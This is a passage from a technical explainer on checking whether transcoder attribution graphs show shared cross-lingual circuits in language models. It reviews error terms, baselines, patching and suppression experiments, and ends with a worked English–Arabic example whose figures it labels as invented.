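The paper doesn't specify whether the error terms were on for this check. The replacement model used for tracing includes them, and they make its output match the original model's by construction, apart from rounding. The smallest model's divergence of 0.0004 would be remarkably low if transcoders replaced all 28 MLPs without error terms, so the error terms may have been on. If they were, the check doesn't test the transcoders. Easy prompts could also explain the low divergence, since each prompt ended in a fixed piece of code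 that left little choice about what kind of token came next.

Even with the error terms off, these figures would be incomplete, because they are averages over the three steps. Anyone using this check to compare languages should switch the error terms off and report each language separately.

### Comparing with unrelated prompts

Two prompts can share features because of their topic, their format or the kind of word that completes them. To find out how much of the overlap comes from these similarities, a researcher needs prompts that share them but require a different computation.

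The memory study contains the numbers for such a comparison. Its prompts came from two memory systems, mem0 and A-MEM, which ask the model to do similar jobs in different formats. For each job, Mao and colleagues took the 30 features that recurred most often across prompts. The table gives the overlaps for the 8-billion-parameter model, with the number of shared features calculated from the IoU:

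| Comparison | IoU | Shared features (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Read with five stored facts and Read with three, in mem0 | 0.579 | 22 |
| Read in mem0 and Read in A-MEM | 0.277 | 13 |
| Read and Write, both in mem0 | 0.111 | 6 |
| Read and Manage, both in mem0 | 0.091 | 5 |
| Write in mem0 and Write in A-MEM | 0.091 | 5 |
| Write and Manage, both in mem0 | 0.053 | 3 |

Read shares 13 features with the same job in another format but only five or six with other jobs in its own format. That is good evidence for something specific to reading from memory. Write shares five features with Write in the other system and six with Read in its own, so its overlap across formats gives little support to a shared circuit for writing. (The two versions of Write also produce different things, since mem0 asks for sentences and A-MEM for keywords.)

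A researcher can turn such figures into a score that is 0 at the level of unrelated prompts and 1 at the level of near-identical ones:

score = (O_matched − O_unrelated) / (O_same − O_unrelated)

For Read, this gives (0.277 − 0.111) / (0.579 − 0.111) ≈ 0.35. The raw IoU of 0.277 is hard to interpret without 0.111 and 0.579, partly because even reducing the stored facts from five to three replaced 8 of the 30 features.

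The score depends on the choice of unrelated prompts. Among the Write prompts in the same model, the average overlap was 0.276 within a category and 0.153 between categories. Unrelated prompts should therefore match the originals in topic, language and format. The comparison can still fail if the transcoder misses one step in Arabic, such as finding the opposite, but does well on the rest.

### Exchanging the error vectors

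If the reconstruction errors on two prompts serve the same function, the model should work about as well with one as with the other. The following experiment, which is a proposal rather than a published result, could test this directly.

Take an Arabic prompt A and its English counterpart B. At one layer and one token position, the MLP output on prompt A is the transcoder's reconstruction plus the error, ŷ_A + e_A. Replace it with ŷ_A + e_B and let the rest of the underlying model run as usual. Then repeat the run with the error removed, so that the output is only ŷ_A. If m is the margin between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, the share of the error's effect that the exchange restores is

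R = (m_exchanged − m_removed) / (m_original − m_removed)

A value near 1 means the English error can replace the Arabic one, and a value near 0 means it works no better than having no error vector. The score is useful only if removing the error noticeably changes the margin, since otherwise the denominator is close to zero.

The experiment needs a control in which the error vector comes from an unrelated Arabic prompt. An error vector may help only by keeping the activations in the range that later layers can handle, in which case almost any error vector of the right length would work. The result is informative if R is high for the matched prompt and low for the unrelated one.

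The two positions have to correspond, which is easiest to ensure at the final token. If the vectors differ in length, the researcher should rescale one to match the other. The English error may also contain information about the output language, so the answer could change from Arabic to English without changing its meaning. Counting the right word in either language as correct avoids mistaking this for a failure.

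A successful exchange would show that later layers respond to the two errors in much the same way, but not that the model produced them in the same way, since the cause of each error lies in earlier layers.

### Repeating the comparison with another dictionary

An overlap that appears with only one transcoder may be an artifact of that transcoder. One test is to repeat the comparison with a different number of features, sparsity, or random seed, or with per-layer transcoders instead of a cross-layer transcoder.

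Mao and colleagues compared Write and Read in Google's Gemma-3 4B using two sets of PLTs with the same number of features but different sparsity. With the first set, Write and Read had an overlap of 0.277, or 13 shared features out of 30. With the second set, which allows more features to be active, the overlap was 0.15, or about 8 shared features. The effects of switching off the features also fell by between a sixth and a third, but the shared features were concentrated around layer 31 with both sets.

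Mao and colleagues conclude that the location is reliable but the amount of overlap is not. This also weakens their finding that the overlap between Write and Read rises from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.277 in the 4-billion one. With the second set of transcoders, the larger model's overlap is hardly above the smaller model's. They would need the second set for both models to tell whether overlap grows with size. Comparisons between languages have the same problem, since changing the transcoders can shift the overlap as much as changing the language might.

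The model's own neurons provide a more independent check because they weren't trained to reconstruct an MLP on a particular mix of languages, so a transcoder's training text can't bias them. Ameisen and colleagues built graphs from neurons by setting all activations below a threshold to zero. These graphs scored worse than transcoder graphs on the researchers' measures, but the researchers expect that even neuron graphs would yield useful insights. To compare languages, a researcher can lower the threshold until almost nothing is missing from the graph in either language.

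Comparing neurons can instead overstate overlap, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things and can be active on an English and an Arabic prompt for different reasons. If transcoders show little overlap and neurons show a lot, neither result should settle whether the prompts share a mechanism. If both show more overlap for translations than for unrelated prompts, the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of units. But all these graphs freeze attention, so neither comparison can reveal differences in where the model attends.

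### Changing features in the underlying model

Except for the exchange of errors, the tests so far compare descriptions of the model. To find out whether a feature affects the model's output, a researcher has to change the feature and observe what happens. If the same features drive the answers to two prompts, suppressing them should damage both answers.

This is complicated with a CLT because each feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature at layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the change at layer 2 may have caused part of the change at layer 3. Adding the feature's vectors at both layers while the model runs would then count that part twice.

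Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model normally and record the MLP outputs.
2. Choose a range of layers and calculate how the feature's contribution to each of them would change.
3. Add these changes to the recorded outputs, and hold the MLPs in the range at the resulting values.
4. Let the model compute the later layers as usual, with attention patterns still frozen.

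Within the range, the MLP outputs are fixed, so the change has no indirect effects through them. After the range, the underlying model's own MLPs respond to the change.

This procedure almost guarantees some of the results. If a researcher multiplies the activation of feature A by M, the direct effect on the pre-activation of a later feature B is

Δh_B = (M − 1) · a_A · w_A→B

The experiment uses the same decoder vectors, attention patterns and encoder vector as the graph, so its result has to agree with the graph if the range ends at B's layer, and almost has to agree if it ends elsewhere.

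Suppose the graph contains a chain where A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the answer. Ameisen and colleagues explain that when someone suppresses A, the effect on B comes "for free", and the informative effects are those on C and the answer. So if someone suppresses a "small" feature in English and Arabic and the next feature in the graph weakens in both, the result adds almost no evidence for a shared circuit.

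Ameisen and colleagues used 20 prompts to test how well attribution graphs predict the effects of switching off a feature. They switched off each feature in the graph over its own layer and the next two, and measured the relative change in every later feature. Influence in the graph and measured effect had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the features with the most influence in the graph tended to have the largest effects, but with many exceptions.

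The correlation includes direct effects, which probably raise it. It also ignores signs, so an effect in the wrong direction would count as a success. A separate correlation for each language, restricted to effects that pass through at least one other feature, would be more useful for comparing languages. A clearly lower correlation for Arabic would mean that the Arabic graphs represent the model less accurately. Perturbation tests on the local replacement model showed that predictions also get worse over many layers.

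### Why researchers push features past zero

Setting a feature to zero often changes the answer very little. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original activation, and they suspect that their interventions capture the mechanisms incompletely. One reason is that the procedure leaves the feature's contributions after the chosen range unchanged. Another may be that other features or error nodes carry part of the same signal.

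A simple calculation shows the effect. If a group of features supplies a share f of a signal, multiplying the group by M leaves f · M + (1 − f) of the signal. This reaches zero when

M = −(1 − f) / f

M is −0.25 for a group that supplies 80 per cent of the signal, −1 for one that supplies 50 per cent, and −4 for one that supplies 20 per cent. If the same group needs a much more negative M in Arabic than in English, it may supply less of the signal in Arabic. The rest could come from a separate route or from error nodes that contain the same step, and the value of M doesn't distinguish between them. The formula also assumes that the model responds linearly, which becomes less plausible as M gets further from zero.

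The effect of suppressing a group also depends on how many features it contains. In the graph for the acronym *DAG*, the group for saying "A" in the second position contained one feature, while the group for the initial D contained six. Suppressing the "A" group at a strength of −1 hardly affected the answer, but suppressing it at −5 changed the answer noticeably.

Mao and colleagues had a similar problem with a fixed number of features. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect rose from 0.224 when they switched off the top 10 Write features to 0.358 when they switched off the top 100. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it barely changed, from 0.697 to 0.721. If a transcoder splits a concept into more features in Arabic, suppressing a fixed number of them could likewise make the circuit look weaker in Arabic, so the test should also vary the number of suppressed features.

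Testing an intervention at only one strength can also mislead. When Mao and colleagues amplified the Write and Read features of the 4-billion-parameter model, its recall of facts fell from 0.838 to 0.218 at five times the normal activation, but was 0.866 at ten times. Testing only at five times would have suggested a very different role for these features than testing only at ten.

A few examples cannot replace a systematic test. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in the sum 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as expected if it now added 9 to 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, while adding 6 to 6 should have given 92.

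Good practice is to choose the features, layers and strengths on one set of prompts and test them on another. Mao and colleagues found their features on 70 per cent of the prompts and measured the effects on the rest. They also suppressed random active features from the same layers and position, which shows how much damage suppressing arbitrary active features does. A comparison of English and Arabic should test the settings chosen in each language on prompts in the other. Otherwise a researcher could pick the layer with the largest effect in each language separately and mistake the result for agreement.

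One weakness of their study is that, by their description, they intervened on the replacement model. If transcoders and fixed error terms replaced the later MLPs, these experiments tested the replacement model rather than the underlying model. Testing a shared-mechanism claim requires keeping the original later MLPs.

If suppressing a set of features damages both answers much more than suppressing random features does, the features contribute to both answers. The model could still have a second route to the answer in either language. Since this test freezes attention, it is worth repeating with attention free to change.

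### Moving features between prompts

Suppression shows that two prompts need the same features, and exchanging features tests whether the model can use what it computed on one prompt to answer the other. For example, synonym features taken from an English prompt led Claude 3.5 Haiku to produce a French synonym. The researchers could predict the specific word, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce.

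In the memory study, Mao and colleagues pooled the most recurrent late-layer features of Write and Read, took the top ten, and copied their activations from one prompt to an unrelated one. They did this 200 times for each combination of prompt types. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the top prediction changed in 110 cases when they copied between Read prompts and 185 when they copied from Read to Write, but only 20 when they copied from Write to Read. Copying other features from the same layers changed no predictions.

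The model did not give the other prompt's answer in any of these cases. The features clearly mattered, but exchanging them only disrupted the original answer. A researcher who counted changed predictions could have reported a shared circuit from 185 successes out of 200. The difference between 185 and 20 is also a reason to exchange features in both directions, from Arabic prompts into English ones and from English into Arabic.

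In another experiment, they gave the 8-billion-parameter model the same questions and facts, with the facts presented either as stored memories or as an ordinary passage. For each format, they calculated a direction by subtracting the average activations of these ten features without any facts from the average with facts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.736, compared with 0.942 for directions calculated from two halves of the memory prompts.

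They then added each direction to prompts of both kinds and measured the change in the model's preference for the answer given in the prompt:

| Direction added | Memory prompts | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| From memory prompts | −2.30 | +1.02 |
| From ordinary passages | −0.02 | +0.32 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only the memory direction has a real function, and that it works only in the memory format, but the signs of the effects make this doubtful. By their own definition, adding the direction should raise the preference for the answer in the prompt, and in a related experiment on the same model it did so slightly (+0.10). Here it lowered that preference in the format it came from. The results show that one vector can have opposite effects in two formats, even when the directions for those formats are fairly similar. Similar activations on two prompts therefore don't guarantee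 that the model uses them in the same way.

A successful exchange in both directions is strong evidence that the later layers use the features the same way in both languages. Neither this exchange nor the Haiku swaps show how much the model normally relies on the features.

### Tracing attention heads without a transcoder

The last kind of test avoids reconstruction error by working with the model's own parts. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to verb endings. It builds on earlier causal case studies, including one that Ruochen Zhang and others presented at ICLR in 2025, which established that circuits can overlap across languages. Gidi and colleagues wanted to know when they do.

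They tested six models from five families on the prompt *Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]*, translated into each language, which the model had to complete with the verb form. After they removed verbs that the models got wrong, 29 languages remained. The tested verb forms change with the subject in 24 of them. They don't change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, and in English only the third person singular differs.

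They used a method called activation patching. For the Spanish verb *comer* ("to eat"), the model might first process a prompt with *tú*, which requires *comes*, and then one with *yo*, which requires *como*. During the second run, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the first run. If Δ is the difference between the logits for the *tú* ending and the *yo* ending, the head's score is

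score = (Δ_patched − Δ_yo) / (Δ_tú − Δ_yo)

A score of 1 means that a single head carries over the whole preference for the *tú* form. The researchers scored every head, which gave a map of important heads for each language and each change of subject. To keep the contrast in one place, they used only verbs whose two forms differ only in the final token. This excluded *conozco* and *conoces*, which already differ in an earlier token.

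Among languages with such endings, the maps of two languages had an average correlation of 0.588, over more than 11,000 comparisons within the same model. The average ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on the change of subject. The standard deviation was 0.32, so the maps were very similar for some pairs of languages and hardly alike for others. On a second measure that also works for languages without endings, pairs in which only one language has endings were much less similar.

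The most useful comparison is within English. In all six models, the English map was closer to those of the languages with endings when the prompt required the third person singular, as in *he speaks*, than when it didn't. Language can't explain this difference, since both kinds of prompt were in English, so the most likely cause is the need for an ending. Researchers could use the same design with transcoders, because two English prompts are likely to have more similar reconstruction errors than an English prompt and an Arabic one.

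Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The maps use absolute values, so a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as a match. Gidi and colleagues also report that the shared heads' attention patterns have an average similarity of about 0.93 across languages, but they describe each head by only three numbers, the shares of its attention on the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else. On average, the important heads put 0.29 of their attention on the pronoun in languages with endings and 0.18 in languages without them, with most of the rest going to other tokens in both. These two average profiles have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, although they present them as clearly different. The 0.93 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from heads that do other jobs.

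Results on attention heads can only partly support a claim about transcoder features, because those features describe the MLPs. If the same head is important in Spanish and Russian, the model probably moves information about the subject through that head in both languages. But the head could still write different vectors in each language, and different features could read them. Gidi and colleagues note that they didn't test the MLPs, which may transform or amplify the heads' outputs.

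Attribution graphs are weakest at explaining attention because they take the attention patterns as given, so head results are most useful there. If two graphs match but the important heads differ, the graphs are probably missing a difference between the prompts. A researcher can also patch a head and measure whether the features downstream of it in the graph change as expected. Patching MLP neurons, as de Varda and colleagues did for sums, would cover the MLP computation without a transcoder.

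### An invented English and Arabic comparison

The numbers in this example are made up. A researcher has 200 pairs of antonym prompts, one in English and one in Arabic, and the model answers all of them correctly. The researcher calculates overlap with the influence-weighted measure and keeps error in the total. The average completeness is 0.82 in English and 0.50 in Arabic.

| Test | Result | Verdict at this point |
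|---|---|---|
| Graph overlap alone | 0.35 between English and Arabic, 0.70 between English paraphrases | The circuits are mostly separate |
| Similar error | 0.58 in the 40 pairs with completeness above 0.75 in both languages | Error may explain much of the gap |
| Unrelated prompts | 0.50 between English antonym prompts and Arabic synonym prompts, in the same 40 pairs | The languages share their handling of the adjective, but perhaps not the step to its opposite |
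| Exchange of errors | R is 0.7 with the matched English error and 0.2 with an unrelated Arabic error | Some of the hidden computation is interchangeable |
| Other dictionaries | Antonym prompts overlap more than the unrelated ones with every dictionary, by 0.03 to 0.11 | Some of the step to the opposite is shared, but the amount is uncertain |
| Suppression of the shared "opposite" features | The answer changes at a strength of −0.5 in English and −3 in Arabic | Both languages use these features, English more heavily |
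| Exchange of features | Arabic synonym features produce an English synonym on 70% of prompts, and English ones an Arabic synonym on 45%, against 3% with unrelated features | The model can use the features of either language in the other |
| Patching of attention heads | Two heads matter in Arabic and have no effect in English | Arabic has an additional route |

The first row alone would suggest that the prompts use separate circuits. The second row removes the main evidence for that conclusion, and the third removes most of the evidence for a shared circuit, because 0.50 of the 0.58 is unrelated to finding opposites.

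The formula above and the strengths in the suppression test suggest that the shared features supply roughly two thirds of the signal in English and a quarter in Arabic. The remaining three quarters in Arabic could come from the same step, hidden in the error nodes, or from a different mechanism.

To help decide between these explanations, the researcher switches off the two Arabic heads and suppresses the shared features again. The Arabic answer now changes at −0.5, as the English answer does, so most of the missing signal came through these heads. All the results fit the claim that the model finds opposites with the same features in both languages, but in Arabic also relies heavily on a second route that it doesn't use in English.
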